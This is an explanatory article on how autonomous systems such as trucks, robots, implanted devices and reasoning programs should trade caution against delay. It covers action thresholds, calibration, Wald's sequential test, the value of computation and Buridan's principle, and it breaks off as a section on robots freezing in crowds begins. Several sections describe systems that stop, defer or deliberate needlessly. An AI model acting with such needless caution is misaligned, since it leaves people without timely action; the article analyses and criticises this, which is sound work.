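# When too much doubt costs more than a mistake: caution and delay in autonomous systems that must act fast

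## When to act on uncertain information

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that chooses its own actions without waiting for a person to approve each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots, spacecraft that land themselves, implanted heart devices, and software agents that run on large language models. None of them has perfect information, because cameras misread shadows, sensors fail, and predictions about what people will do turn out wrong. Engineers therefore build in caution by having the system compare one sensor with another, require a certain level of confidence before it acts, stop when it is unsure, or ask a person.

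Each of these safeguards takes time. On a road, or in the last minute of a descent to the Moon, the situation keeps changing while the system checks, and the delay can do more harm than the mistake the check is meant to prevent. But acting faster is not always better. In randomised trials of implanted defibrillators, which shock a dangerously fast heart back into rhythm, patients did better when the device waited longer before treating them. Setting the right level of caution starts with a short calculation about a single decision.

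### Doubt and waiting

Doubt is a state of belief, and a system can be in doubt without waiting to act. A car's software may estimate a 30% chance of a pedestrian ahead from the data so far. If the car waits until it is sure, it carries on at the same speed and gets closer to the pedestrian, if there is one. Waiting is therefore a choice, just as braking is. People easily confuse doubt with waiting because an unsure person often pauses, and because "do nothing until you know" sounds neutral.

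More than two thousand years ago, the Greek sceptics suspended judgement on nearly every question, and their opponents objected that people who believed nothing could do nothing. They also argued that any sceptic who did act had thereby given up his scepticism (Grgić, 2016, *Apraxia, Appearances, and Beliefs*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010), one story had friends pulling the sceptic Pyrrho out of the path of a wagon. The sceptics replied that action does not need settled belief. Pyrrho's followers acted on how things appeared to them. Carneades, of the rival sceptical school in Plato's Academy, proposed relying on whatever impression was persuasive, with more checking as the stakes rose, if there was time. A man fleeing enemies who thinks he sees an ambush in a ditch should turn away at once, but a man who finds a coiled shape in a dark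 room can poke it with a stick to learn whether it is a rope or a snake. Scholars dispute whether Carneades held this view or only used it against the Stoics (Obdrzalek, 2006, *Living in Doubt*). The reply works either way, because a car can brake on a 30% chance that someone is there without believing it.

### The rule for a single decision

A *false alarm* is acting on a danger or opportunity that isn't there, such as when a car brakes hard for a plastic bag. A *miss* is failing to act, or acting too late, when action was needed, such as when the car hits a pedestrian. The *action threshold* is the probability or confidence the system requires before it acts. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and only better information reduces both.

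Where should the threshold sit? Call the probability that the danger is real p, the cost of a false alarm C_false and the cost of a miss C_miss. Suppose for the moment that acting in time averts the harm completely, and that leaving a harmless situation alone costs nothing. Acting then costs something only when the danger is absent, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_false. Holding back costs something only when the danger is real, so its expected loss is p × C_miss. Acting is the better bet when

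(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

and collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

**act when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)**

The probability threshold for acting depends only on the ratio between the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a miss. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a miss does 50 times as much harm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. In that case, a car should brake when there is a 3% chance that braking is needed, even though it will brake for nothing 97 times in 100.

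A system with the same losses for misses and false alarms that requires 90% confidence before braking will not brake at p = 0.3. Its expected loss is then 0.3 × 50 = 15, whereas braking would have had an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. By the same formula, a 90% threshold is correct only if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. That is true of some actions, but a designer who picks 90% because it sounds careful has assumed it without checking.

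Actions rarely prevent all of the harm. If acting prevents only a fraction e of the loss, then e × C_miss replaces C_miss in the formula. The threshold is 1/26 (just under 4%) if braking prevents half of the harm, and 1/6 (about 17%) if it is so late that it prevents only a tenth. Usually, e shrinks as the system waits. The *cost of delay* is the loss from each further unit of time spent waiting, checking or reasoning. If each second removes a tenth of what braking could save, then at p = 0.3 a one-second check adds an expected loss of 0.3 × 50 × 0.1 = 1.5. The check could save at most 0.7, the expected loss from a false alarm, so it isn't worth making even if it would remove all doubt. Checking can be worthwhile when the danger develops more slowly or the check is quicker, and the theory of sequential testing can be used to calculate how long to continue.

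### Calibration and fallbacks

The rule gives good decisions only if p is well *calibrated*, meaning that danger is real about as often as the system predicts. When the system estimates a 30% chance of danger, for example, the danger should be real about 30% of the time.

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated drives into ten equal groups by how uncertain the driving model was. Failures (collisions, leaving the road, not finishing) rose from 1.01% in the least uncertain group to 14.96% in the most uncertain. The researchers fitted a curve that converts the uncertainty score into a probability of failure. On maps not used to fit the curve, the predicted and actual failure rates differed by an average of only 1.4 percentage points.

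Whether a vehicle should stop when it is highly uncertain depends on how much worse a failure would be than a needless stop. Even in the most uncertain group, 85 of every 100 drives went fine. If a failure is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for stopping is a 2% chance of failure, so the vehicle should stop in the most uncertain group and carry on in the least uncertain. If a failure is only five times as bad, the threshold is about 17%, and the average drive in even the most uncertain group falls below it. Both answers assume that stopping would prevent the failure, which is plainly untrue when the failure is "not finishing".

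A *fallback action* is what a system does when it is too unsure to choose. In driving, the usual ones are slowing down, pulling over, stopping and switching on the hazard lights. According to *When Stopping Fails* (2026), the industry's standard vocabulary treats them as ways to reach a "minimal risk condition" once the vehicle can no longer operate safely within the conditions its makers designed it for. The term slightly overstates what they achieve. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that simply stopping does not necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because that depends on where the vehicle stops and what is around it. A fallback has its own drawbacks, which should be weighed along with those of the other options.

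Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, put them there. They studied robots that act when their uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise defer to a fallback, and they wrote the expected cost of a threshold as a sum of two parts:

(cost of an error × error rate when acting × share of cases in which the robot acts) + (cost of deferring × share of cases in which it defers)

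When the penalty for an error was half that for a deferral, the best policy was to act on every prediction. When it was twenty times as large, the best policy was to defer often, whenever uncertainty exceeded 0.236 on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of threshold mattered far more than the method for measuring uncertainty. In a test of recognising everyday activities from wearable cameras, acting on only the most confident tenth of predictions cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%. Swapping one common uncertainty formula for another changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

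In the same figures, the robot defers nine decisions in ten and still gets one in five of the rest wrong, so caution can do little to make up for a weak model. The fallback also mattered. When Gaus and colleagues replaced waiting safely with driving straight on, in a simple simulation of a robot passing through a narrow gap, both cost and collisions rose substantially. Their formula gives every deferral the same penalty, which they acknowledge is a simplification. When the surroundings keep moving, a deferral does more harm the longer it lasts.

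### Six ways to be too cautious

A system can act too late for quite different reasons. The delays look alike from the outside, but their fixes have little in common.

| What goes wrong | How it causes delay | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated uncertainty | The system's estimate of its own doubt is larger than its real error rate warrants | Recalibrate the estimate against the record of how often the system is right |
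| Threshold set too high | The estimate is sound, but the system demands more confidence than the costs justify | Recompute the threshold from the costs of a false alarm and a miss |
| Added verification wait | The evidence has already crossed the threshold, and the system still holds the action for a further check | Shorten or remove the wait, or begin a mild form of the action during it |
| Distrust of good data | A plausibility test throws out a correct reading | Correct the test, and give rejected readings a way back in |
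| Deferral to a busy person | The system passes the decision to someone who cannot answer in time | Ask less often, add staff, or specify what to do when no answer comes |
| Reasoning that runs too long | Computation uses up the time that the action needed | Cap the thinking time, or keep a usable action ready while the thinking goes on |

The wrong fix can have no effect or do harm. If a system acts only at 80% confidence, and its detector is right 95% of the time when it reports 60%, the problem is that the detector overstates its uncertainty. Lowering the threshold to 60% would let the system act on these detections, but it would also allow every other action whose 60% confidence was accurate. A lower threshold would do almost nothing for a car that recognises an obstacle correctly but waits a second to make sure before braking, because the threshold didn't cause the delay. The car's problem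 is *latency*, the time between observing a situation and the action taking effect. Asking people questions also adds latency, and whether the answer is worth the wait has to be calculated separately.

### A truck that brakes when its networks disagree

The simplest way to build doubt into a machine is to have it switch to a fallback when its measured uncertainty exceeds a set limit. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) did this for a simulated 16-metre truck on a three-lane, one-way highway. The truck learned by trial and error, using ten neural networks that each estimated how much future reward every available action would bring. The networks started from different random settings and learned from different samples of experience, so their estimates became similar for situations that were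 common in training but still differed for those that were rare or absent.

The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean. In ordinary traffic this settled at around 0.01, so they set the limit at 0.02. The truck took the most promising action whose disagreement was within the limit. If there was none, it fell back on staying in its lane and braking hard.

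The researchers then tested the truck in situations that were not in its training. In one test, a car stood still on the highway 300 metres ahead, with slower traffic blocking the next lane. A comparison truck with a single network and no measure of uncertainty braked too late and hit it. The ten networks, on average, also rated keeping speed as the best action. But as soon as the stopped car came within the 200-metre sensor range, their disagreement passed the limit, and the truck braked in time. In another test, a car came up from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second, about 200 km/h. Disagreement was too high for a lane change but acceptable for staying in lane and slowing gently, so the truck did that and overtook once the car had passed.

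In both tests caution was the right answer. The researchers left the limit switched off during the ordinary test drives, so the study did not count needless hard braking. They also tested only one value of the limit. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, applied the method to intersections, where a limit of 0.2 removed every collision in the ordinary test drives. That is ten times the highway limit, although the formula is the same. The meaning of a raw disagreement score does not carry over from one system to another. This fits the argument of Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, that an uncertainty measure gets its meaning from how the rest of the system uses it. The intersection study left a systematic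 way of choosing the limit to future work.

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021), a follow-up to the highway study, did vary the limit. A 12-metre truck had to cross a busy junction with blocked sightlines, and the fallback was to stop before the junction if there was still room. Here the limit applied to doubt about what the traffic would do, measured by the spread of outcomes the truck predicted for its move, rather than to disagreement between networks.

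| Limit on predicted spread | One network: collisions | One network: crossing time | Ten networks: collisions | Ten networks: crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 33.0 s | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 3.0 | 0.5% | 34.7 s | 0.6% | 33.8 s |
| 2.0 | 0.2% | 39.2 s | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 61.2 s | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

As the limit gets stricter, each avoided collision requires much more delay. For the single network, going from no limit to 2.0 avoids 15 collisions per thousand crossings, with about seven minutes of added truck time for each. Going from 2.0 to 1.0 avoids two more, with about three hours for each. Three hours of delay is still much less harmful than a real collision, so on these numbers the strictest setting may well be the right one. But the simulation counted delay only as lost time. No traffic queued behind the truck, so rear-end collisions and risky overtaking couldn't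 occur. The simulated cars also ignored the truck completely, a deliberate choice that raised the number of collisions.

The study also tightened the limit on disagreement in tests where crossing cars drove faster than any in training. Collisions fell almost to zero, but more trucks failed to cross within the 100 seconds allowed. The most useful result may be that the ten-network truck with separate, moderate limits on both kinds of doubt had no collisions and crossed in 48.9 seconds, compared with 71.1 seconds under one strict limit.

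These experiments, from 2020 and 2021, used small networks trained on a desktop computer, but their design, in which an uncertainty threshold triggers a fallback, is still in use. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, call it a common approach, but object that the thresholds often suit only particular scenarios and that fallbacks such as braking can hold up traffic. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, add that safety filters of fixed strictness cause premature braking and excessive yielding because they treat confident and uncertain decisions alike. Their alternative gradually tightens the safety constraints as uncertainty grows, and they report a better balance of safety and speed in simulated junctions. Hoel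 and colleagues had already suggested a sliding scale in 2020. The gains from a hard limit can also be small. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a safety rule with a variance threshold reduced collisions with vehicles from 1.1 to 1.02 per kilometre on one benchmark.

The closest recent test of the 2020 design comes from a chemistry laboratory. Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-CHEM*, trained sets of up to fifteen networks to move a robot arm by imitating demonstrations, and handed control to a slower, rule-based program when the networks disagreed. They tried three limits. The strict one sat at the level that 90% of the disagreement readings in successful runs stayed below, the middle one at 95% and the loose one at 99%. With ten networks, the simulated arm succeeded this often:

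| Task | No switching | Strict limit | Middle limit | Loose limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a vial or beaker | 93.0% | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Pick up and place | 69.0% | 96.3% | 97.0% | 86.4% |
| Insert a vial in a rack | 55.0% | 67.3% | 62.7% | 58.0% |

Switching helped everywhere, but the best limit depended on the task. For lifting, where the networks were already good, the strict limit did worse than the loose one. For insertion, where they were poor, the strict limit did better with five, ten and fifteen networks, although some of the gaps are within the variation between repeated runs. Caution also caused accidents, because the switch sometimes came at a bad moment in a lift and the rule-based program then tipped the object over. The switch also missed some errors, as a vial could sit crooked in the rack without the disagreement reaching the limit.

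Misses made with high confidence are harder to fix, because no threshold setting catches them reliably. Gaus and colleagues trained a model without a fifth of the activity types, then tested it on them. The model, which used a simple confidence score rather than a set of networks, was more confident about the unfamiliar activities than the familiar ones, averaging 0.738 against 0.663. A stricter threshold would have tended to send the familiar cases to the fallback first.

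## How long to gather evidence before acting

The threshold rule for a single decision uses the evidence the system already has. Most systems can also take another reading, which makes the estimate more precise but takes time. To test military equipment during the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method for deciding when to stop taking readings. Earlier inspection schemes took a second sample only if the first gave an unclear result, and one from 1943 allowed many stages of sampling, according to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, extended the idea by weighing the evidence again after every observation.

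### Wald's test

Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* chooses between two explanations, such as "there is an obstacle ahead" and "the road is clear". It works like this:

1. Take an observation and calculate how probable it would be under each explanation. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 means the observation is three times as probable if there is an obstacle.
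2. Add the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. The ratios of independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add.
3. If the total has reached an upper boundary, act as if there is an obstacle. If it has reached a lower boundary, treat the road as clear. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The designer sets the boundaries from the error rates that seem tolerable:

upper boundary = log[(1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate]

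lower boundary = log[miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)]

If both error rates are 5%, the boundaries are ±log 19, or about ±2.94. When the two explanations start out equally likely, a total of 2.94 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, or a probability of 95%. The boundary is therefore an action threshold expressed in log odds. *The sequential probability ratio test* (MIT course notes, 2003) shows that the formulas are exact if the total lands precisely on a boundary. Usually the last observation takes the total slightly past it. The figures below ignore this overshoot, so a real test would take slightly longer and make slightly fewer errors.

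Suppose a sensor's readings average +0.5 when there is an obstacle and −0.5 when there isn't, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A single reading is weak evidence, because 31% of readings have the wrong sign. With these numbers, the log-likelihood ratio of a reading equals the reading itself, so the test adds up the readings. Readings of 0.9, −0.3, 1.4, 0.2 and 1.1 give running totals of 0.9, 0.6, 2.0, 2.2 and 3.3. The fifth total exceeds the threshold of 2.94, so the system acts.

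If there is an obstacle, the test ends at +2.94 in 95% of runs and at −2.94 in the other 5%, so the average final total is 2.65. Each reading adds 0.5 on average, so by Wald's identity the test takes an average of 2.65 / 0.5 = 5.3 readings. A test with a fixed number of readings would need 11 for the same error rates.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test with false-alarm and miss rates at least as low as those of Wald's test needs at least as many observations on average, whichever of the two explanations is true. The MIT notes call this "unexpectedly strong", because one might have hoped to speed up decisions about obstacles by accepting slower decisions about clear roads. In one exercise from the notes, each observation either doubles or halves the odds, so the odds never overshoot the stopping threshold. A fixed-length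 test needs 23 observations to bring both error rates below 5%. Wald's test, stopping when one explanation leads by five doublings, averages about 14 observations and is wrong 3% of the time.

### The price of 99.9% certainty

The proof shows how to reach a given error rate quickly, but not which error rate to choose. That choice depends on the penalties for wrong decisions and for taking more readings. In the sensor example, suppose a wrong decision of either kind has a penalty of 100 and each reading has a penalty of 1.

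| Error rate | Boundaries | Average readings | Expected cost of errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±2.20 | 3.5 | 10 | 13.5 |
| 5% | ±2.94 | 5.3 | 5 | 10.3 |
| 2% | ±3.89 | 7.5 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 1% | ±4.60 | 9.0 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 0.1% | ±6.91 | 13.8 | 0.1 | 13.9 |

The total is lowest at an error rate of about 2.3%. Demanding 99.9% certainty raises it by nearly half, slightly more than settling for 90% does. The 99.9% setting would be right if a wrong decision were as bad as taking about 2,000 extra readings instead of 100.

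Too much caution adds a fairly short delay here, since each tenfold cut in the error rate takes only about 4.6 more readings, but that assumes the evidence clearly favours one side. Something on the road might give readings that average zero because it resembles an obstacle in some respects and a shadow in others. The running total then has no drift towards either boundary, and the average number of readings before a decision is roughly the square of the boundary. That is about 9 readings at the 5% setting and 48 at the 0.1% setting. A strict boundary therefore adds the most delay when extra readings are least useful. Wald and Wolfowitz's proof doesn't cover these cases, because neither of the two explanations is true.

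More caution can mean guarding against misses or against false alarms, and the two delay different decisions. Suppose the designer still accepts false alarms 5% of the time but wants to miss only one obstacle in a thousand. The upper boundary barely moves, from 2.94 to 3.00, while the lower one drops from −2.94 to −6.86. The system now acts on a real obstacle after about 6 readings on average, but takes about 13 to declare a clear road clear. Caution about misses therefore delays the "all clear" far more than the braking, and the long waits before braking come from caution about false alarms.

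All these figures depend on the readings being independent. Video frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart often aren't, because the same patch of glare can cause the same mistake in every frame. A test that counts ten copies of one mistake as ten separate pieces of evidence reaches a boundary too soon and understates its chance of error. Readings can also vary in how long they take. *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation* (Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz, 2025) analyses tests in which each observation has a random cost and the decision maker can abandon an observation whose cost grows too high, but gets no information from it.

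### Why a deadline lowers the bar

Wald's boundaries are constant because, in his problem, every reading carries the same penalty and there is always time for another. A car approaching an obstacle, however, has a last moment at which braking still works. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, added such a deadline to Wald's problem. The penalty is 1 for a wrong choice, a small amount c for each step of delay, and d for reaching the deadline without choosing. They assumed that d is at least 0.5, the expected penalty for a blind guess. They proved that the best policy still has an upper and a lower boundary, but that the two move towards each other over time and eventually meet.

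The last steps before the deadline in their problem can be worked out by hand. In their simulations, each observation is a "yes" or a "no", with "yes" having a probability of 55% under one explanation and 45% under the other. Each step of delay carries a penalty of 0.001. With no deadline, the system should keep observing until one explanation is about 93% likely. Suppose instead that only one more observation can arrive before a fixed deadline. That observation can change the choice only if the current probability of either explanation is between 45% and 55%. Given the delay penalty, the system should wait only if that probability is between 45.1% and 54.9%. With two observations left, waiting is still worthwhile at 55% but not at 60%, where even two contrary observations couldn't reverse the choice.

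A system that is 60% sure should keep looking when it has plenty of time and act when it has almost none, because the remaining observations could improve the decision more in the first case than in the second.

Frazier and Yu's general proof compares two curves. The expected loss from choosing immediately is highest when the evidence is evenly balanced. When one explanation is certain, the only loss is the time already spent. The expected loss from waiting is a flatter curve that lies above the first at both ends, because someone who already knows the answer gains nothing by looking again. Waiting is better where its curve is the lower one, which happens over a single range of probabilities in the middle or not at all. Each time step raises the expected loss from choosing by c. It raises the expected loss from waiting by at least c, and by more if the deadline has become more pressing, so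 the range where waiting is better gets narrower.

A system rarely knows its deadline exactly. In simulations with an average deadline of 40 steps, greater uncertainty about the deadline brought the boundaries together earlier, because time was more likely to run out at an early step. A shorter average deadline and a higher penalty for missing it had the same effect, though the shift grew only with the logarithm of the penalty, d.

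The result holds only if the chance of the deadline arriving soon does not fall as time passes. A hazard that strikes either early or much later breaks this condition, because a system that has got through the early danger may have good reason to act less urgently. The result also depends on the penalty for running out of time. If that penalty is smaller than the penalty for guessing, the range in which waiting is better may widen as the deadline approaches. A robot that can safely do nothing is in this position, so whether its bar for acting should fall depends on how good its fallback action is.

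### When more thinking is worth the time

A machine can also delay while it works through readings it already has. A chess program searches more lines of play, and a language model can write out more reasoning before it answers. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a search as a decision, with a value measured in the same units as the value of a move. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the final choice minus the value of the time it takes. In Russell's 1990 follow-up, *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, the program keeps doing the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive value, then takes the move that looks best.

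More analysis improves the expected result only if it could change the choice. Suppose a robot's best option, A, is worth 10, and its next best, B, looks worth 8. One more second of analysis has a 20% chance of raising the estimate for B to 14 and an 80% chance of lowering it to 6.5. If the estimate rises, the robot switches to B and gains 4. Otherwise it stays with A and gains nothing. The expected improvement is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the analysis is worthwhile if the delay reduces the value of acting by 0.5, but not if it reduces it by 1. If the analysis could never raise the estimate for B above 10, it would be worth nothing, however much doubt it removed.

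A program can save a great deal of work by ignoring computations that can't matter. Russell tested a program that does this at the board game Othello against a standard search that looked six moves ahead and judged positions in the same way. The selective program won six of eight games and examined about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for its opponent. Eight games are too few to show that it played better, but the sixtyfold difference in positions examined is unlikely to be due to luck.

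Calculating the exact value of a computation would require planning every later computation too, so Russell and Wefald valued each step as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption fails in general, though their program still beat a standard one. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) showed that this shortcut can stop too early but never too late, because whenever it recommends more thinking, the perfect policy does too. It can stop too early because changing a decision often takes several pieces of evidence, none of which would be enough alone. In Frazier and Yu's yes-or-no example, a system that is 58% sure gains nothing from one more observation but might gain from three.

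Hay and colleagues also proved that the average number of computations under the best policy can't exceed the value of knowing the answer perfectly, divided by the loss each computation adds. In the sensor example, a blind guess has an expected loss of 50 and each reading adds a loss of 1, so the best policy averages at most 50 readings. Individual runs can go on longer. When new evidence cancels out the old, the system is back where it started, and if another reading was worth taking then, it still is, because the time already spent can't be recovered. Even the best policy will occasionally lose more by taking readings than the decision was worth, although the chance of a very long run shrinks exponentially with its length.

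*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applies the same reasoning to a medical emergency. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a mechanical ventilator quickly, because delay risks a cardiac arrest. If she isn't, the ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and a dangerous infection. A program estimates the probability of respiratory failure from a network of 37 linked medical variables. The estimate starts as a wide range and narrows as the program solves more of the problem.

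On the computer Horvitz and colleagues used, the range of possible probabilities halved about every 36 seconds. Solving all 144 parts of the problem to get the exact probability would have taken nearly half an hour, at 12 seconds each. But the doctor only needs to know whether the probability is above the threshold for treatment. Once the whole range lies on one side of that threshold, further calculation cannot change the recommendation. In sample runs, this could happen well before the program finished. Horvitz and colleagues also assumed that the benefit of treatment falls with time until treating the patient is no better than not treating, so the threshold moves while the program calculates.

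People seem to follow something like this rule. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12 million online games. They measured the benefit of thinking in each position by comparing the moves a chess engine chose after a shallow search and after a deep one. Players spent more time on positions where the deep search found a much better move, and stronger players did so more consistently. Russek and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that players consciously weigh how long to think. A learned feel for critical positions would produce the same pattern.

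Deciding whether to think also takes time. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, argued that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem, and so is seldom useful in full. A chess program that always finds the right move is also useless if it takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Russell and Subramanian proposed judging the program as a whole by how well it performs on its actual hardware, in the situations it will meet. By that standard, a crude time limit that an engineer tuned in advance can outperform a sophisticated calculation that the machine has to repeat before every move.

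### Rules that plan for the worst

Every calculation so far requires probabilities, which a designer may not trust. One alternative is to list everything that could happen, find each option's worst outcome, and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Engineers call this worst-case or robust decision making.

*Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model* (LaValle, 2020) shows how choosing the option with the best worst outcome can go wrong. A friend offers either €1 in cash or a cheque for €1,000, which might bounce. The cash is worth €1 at worst and the cheque nothing, so the rule selects the cash. It does so even if the friend is rich and entirely reliable, because it cannot use that information. In terms of expected money, the cash is better only if the cheque has more than a 99.9% chance of bouncing.

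Sensors raise the same problem. A sonar sometimes fails to detect its own echo and reports an infinite distance. If the designer includes that failure in a worst-case analysis, the analysis can find the sonar useless, even though it is right nearly all the time. If the designer leaves it out, the analysis produces a guarantee that will sometimes be false for the real sonar. Wald's test can't guarantee a correct decision either. In the sensor example, no finite run of readings completely rules out the other explanation, so requiring an error rate of zero puts the test's boundaries at infinity and the system never acts.

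Defenders of robust rules reply that a made-up probability can be worse than none. LaValle accepts that dropping probabilities avoids most of the difficulty of choosing and justifying them. The designer also decides which outcomes count as possible. If a bank has guaranteed the cheque, bouncing is no longer one of them, and the worst-case rule selects the €1,000. A milder kind of robust rule allows for a range of probabilities. If the chance of bouncing is between 0 and 10%, the cheque is worth at least €900 on average, so the rule selects it. Another compares regrets instead of outcomes. You could miss out on €999 by taking the cash but only €1 by taking the cheque, so this rule also selects the cheque.

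LaValle answers that worst-case rules don't really avoid probabilities. Almost any worst-case decision is the same choice one would make after assigning nearly all the probability to the bad outcome, and that assignment needs justifying like any other. The defence of worst-case rules is strongest where the limits are physical, such as the longest distance a vehicle needs to stop on a wet road, or where an opponent is trying to cause the worst outcome. It is much weaker for common events whose frequency anyone could measure. A car that compared only the worst outcomes would never drive, because almost any drive could end in a collision.

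### Buridan's Principle

The rules above require a machine to finish comparing its evidence with a boundary. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) argued in *Buridan's Principle* that no physical device can guarantee this within a fixed time. He named the principle after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, who is associated with the story of an ass that starves midway between two equal bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

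Lamport expressed the story mathematically. One bale is at position 0, the other is at position 1, and the ass starts at some point x between them. An ass that starts at 0 is still there an hour later, and one that starts at 1 is still at 1. If the laws of physics are continuous, a tiny change in the starting point makes only a tiny change in where the ass is after an hour, so its final position cannot jump from 0 to 1 as x increases. There must therefore be a range of starting points from which the ass hasn't reached either bale. The same argument works for a day or a month, although the range may become extremely narrow. More generally, no device can turn a continuously varying input into one of two separate choices and always finish by a set time.

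A rule telling Buridan's ass to go left whenever it can't make up its mind would not solve the problem, because the ass would then have to decide whether it can make up its mind, which is another two-way choice with a continuous input. Random vibration makes it impossible to starve the ass deliberately, but the ass could still starve by accident. Vibration will knock a balanced ball off a knife edge, but it is just as likely to nudge a falling ball back into balance.

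Lamport's more practical example is a driver who stops at an unguarded railway crossing as a train approaches. A driver who arrives early enough crosses and one who arrives late enough waits, but by the same argument, some arrival times in between leave the car on the track. In a person this would look like hesitation, with a foot moving between the brake and the accelerator. Lamport called it an open question whether this has killed anyone, and noted that accident investigators wouldn't look for a cause they had never heard of. In a later note on *Buridan's Principle* (1984), he recalled finding a psychology paper on how long people take to choose between two nearly equal options. Its formula gave an infinite time for exactly equal options and fitted the data perfectly, but the author drew a curve that stayed finite and never mentioned the difference.

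Computers can fail because a circuit takes too long to decide. A keyboard or network card can send a signal at any moment, but the processor checks for signals at the ticks of its own clock. A circuit called an *arbiter* decides whether a signal arrived before or after a tick. Suppose 0 volts stands for "no" and 5 volts for "yes". If the signal is changing at the moment of the check, the arbiter can hang at around 2.5 volts, a condition engineers call metastability. Some parts of the machine may then read the voltage as "yes" and others as "no". Either answer would be fine, because handling the signal one instruction later does no harm, but the machine can fail if the arbiter settles on neither. Lamport thought that some computers probably crashed once or twice a week because of this before designers recognised the problem.

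Waiting a little longer greatly reduces the chance that the arbiter fails to decide in time. The balance point is unstable, like the top of a hill, and the further the voltage moves from it, the faster the circuit's feedback pushes it away. Suppose the distance from balance doubles every nanosecond. The arbiter is still undecided after 10 nanoseconds only if its voltage started within about a thousandth of the distance from balance needed for a decision, and after 30 nanoseconds only if it started within about a billionth. If all starting points in that distance are equally likely, those fractions are also the chances of failure. Each extra nanosecond halves the chance, so it falls exponentially. It never reaches zero, but designers can easily make it much smaller than the chance of a broken component. In Lamport's example, a processor gives the arbiter three instructions to settle instead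 of one.

The argument depends on continuity, which Lamport defended but couldn't prove for every physical system. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* objects that continuity must be proved in each case, because some reasonable models that mix continuous and discrete quantities allow a perfectly reliable arbiter. No experiment can settle the matter either, because, as Lamport acknowledged, an arbiter that hangs for a week might still always decide within a year. But tests can show that delays are sometimes far longer than usual. A circuit built to find the balance point can make an arbiter that normally takes a microsecond hang for milliseconds.

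In an autonomous vehicle, the danger the principle describes arises where the computer converts continuous signals into digits or receives messages out of step with its clock. Ordinary software is less affected, because a running total and a boundary stored in memory are both digital, and comparing them takes a predictable time. The principle therefore does not justify having a machine deliberate for seconds because a decision is close, and the waits that make arbiters reliable are far too short to matter on a road.

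Adding a third option, such as "stop if unsure", can't remove every borderline case, because it replaces the line between "go" and "wait" with one line between "go" and "unsure" and another between "unsure" and "wait". It can still help a great deal. Lamport describes a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road, who has to pass it on the left or the right. At full speed, the driver will hit the tree from some starting positions. A driver who slows down smoothly, according to how close the car will come to the tree, can always stop before reaching it. In rare cases the car may then sit there for a while without going either way, which is acceptable only because waiting in front of a tree is safe.

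## Robots that stop in crowds

A robot can wait safely in front of a tree because the tree doesn't move, but people in a busy dining hall do, and each person who passes closes one gap and may open another. If a robot's software rates every way forward as too dangerous, the robot halts or makes long detours, even where a person would walk straight through. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described this *freezing robot problem* in their 2010 paper *Unfreezing the Robot*. A frozen robot fails at its job and also gets in the way, as stalled robotaxis did in San Francisco during a blackout in 2025.

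### How predictions fill a room

To plan a path, a robot has to predict where each person will be as it moves. Many systems start from a Kalman filter, which projects a person's estimated position and velocity forward in time and widens the margin of error at each step until a new measurement arrives. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, warns of an "uncertainty explosion", in which predictions soon become too vague to plan with.

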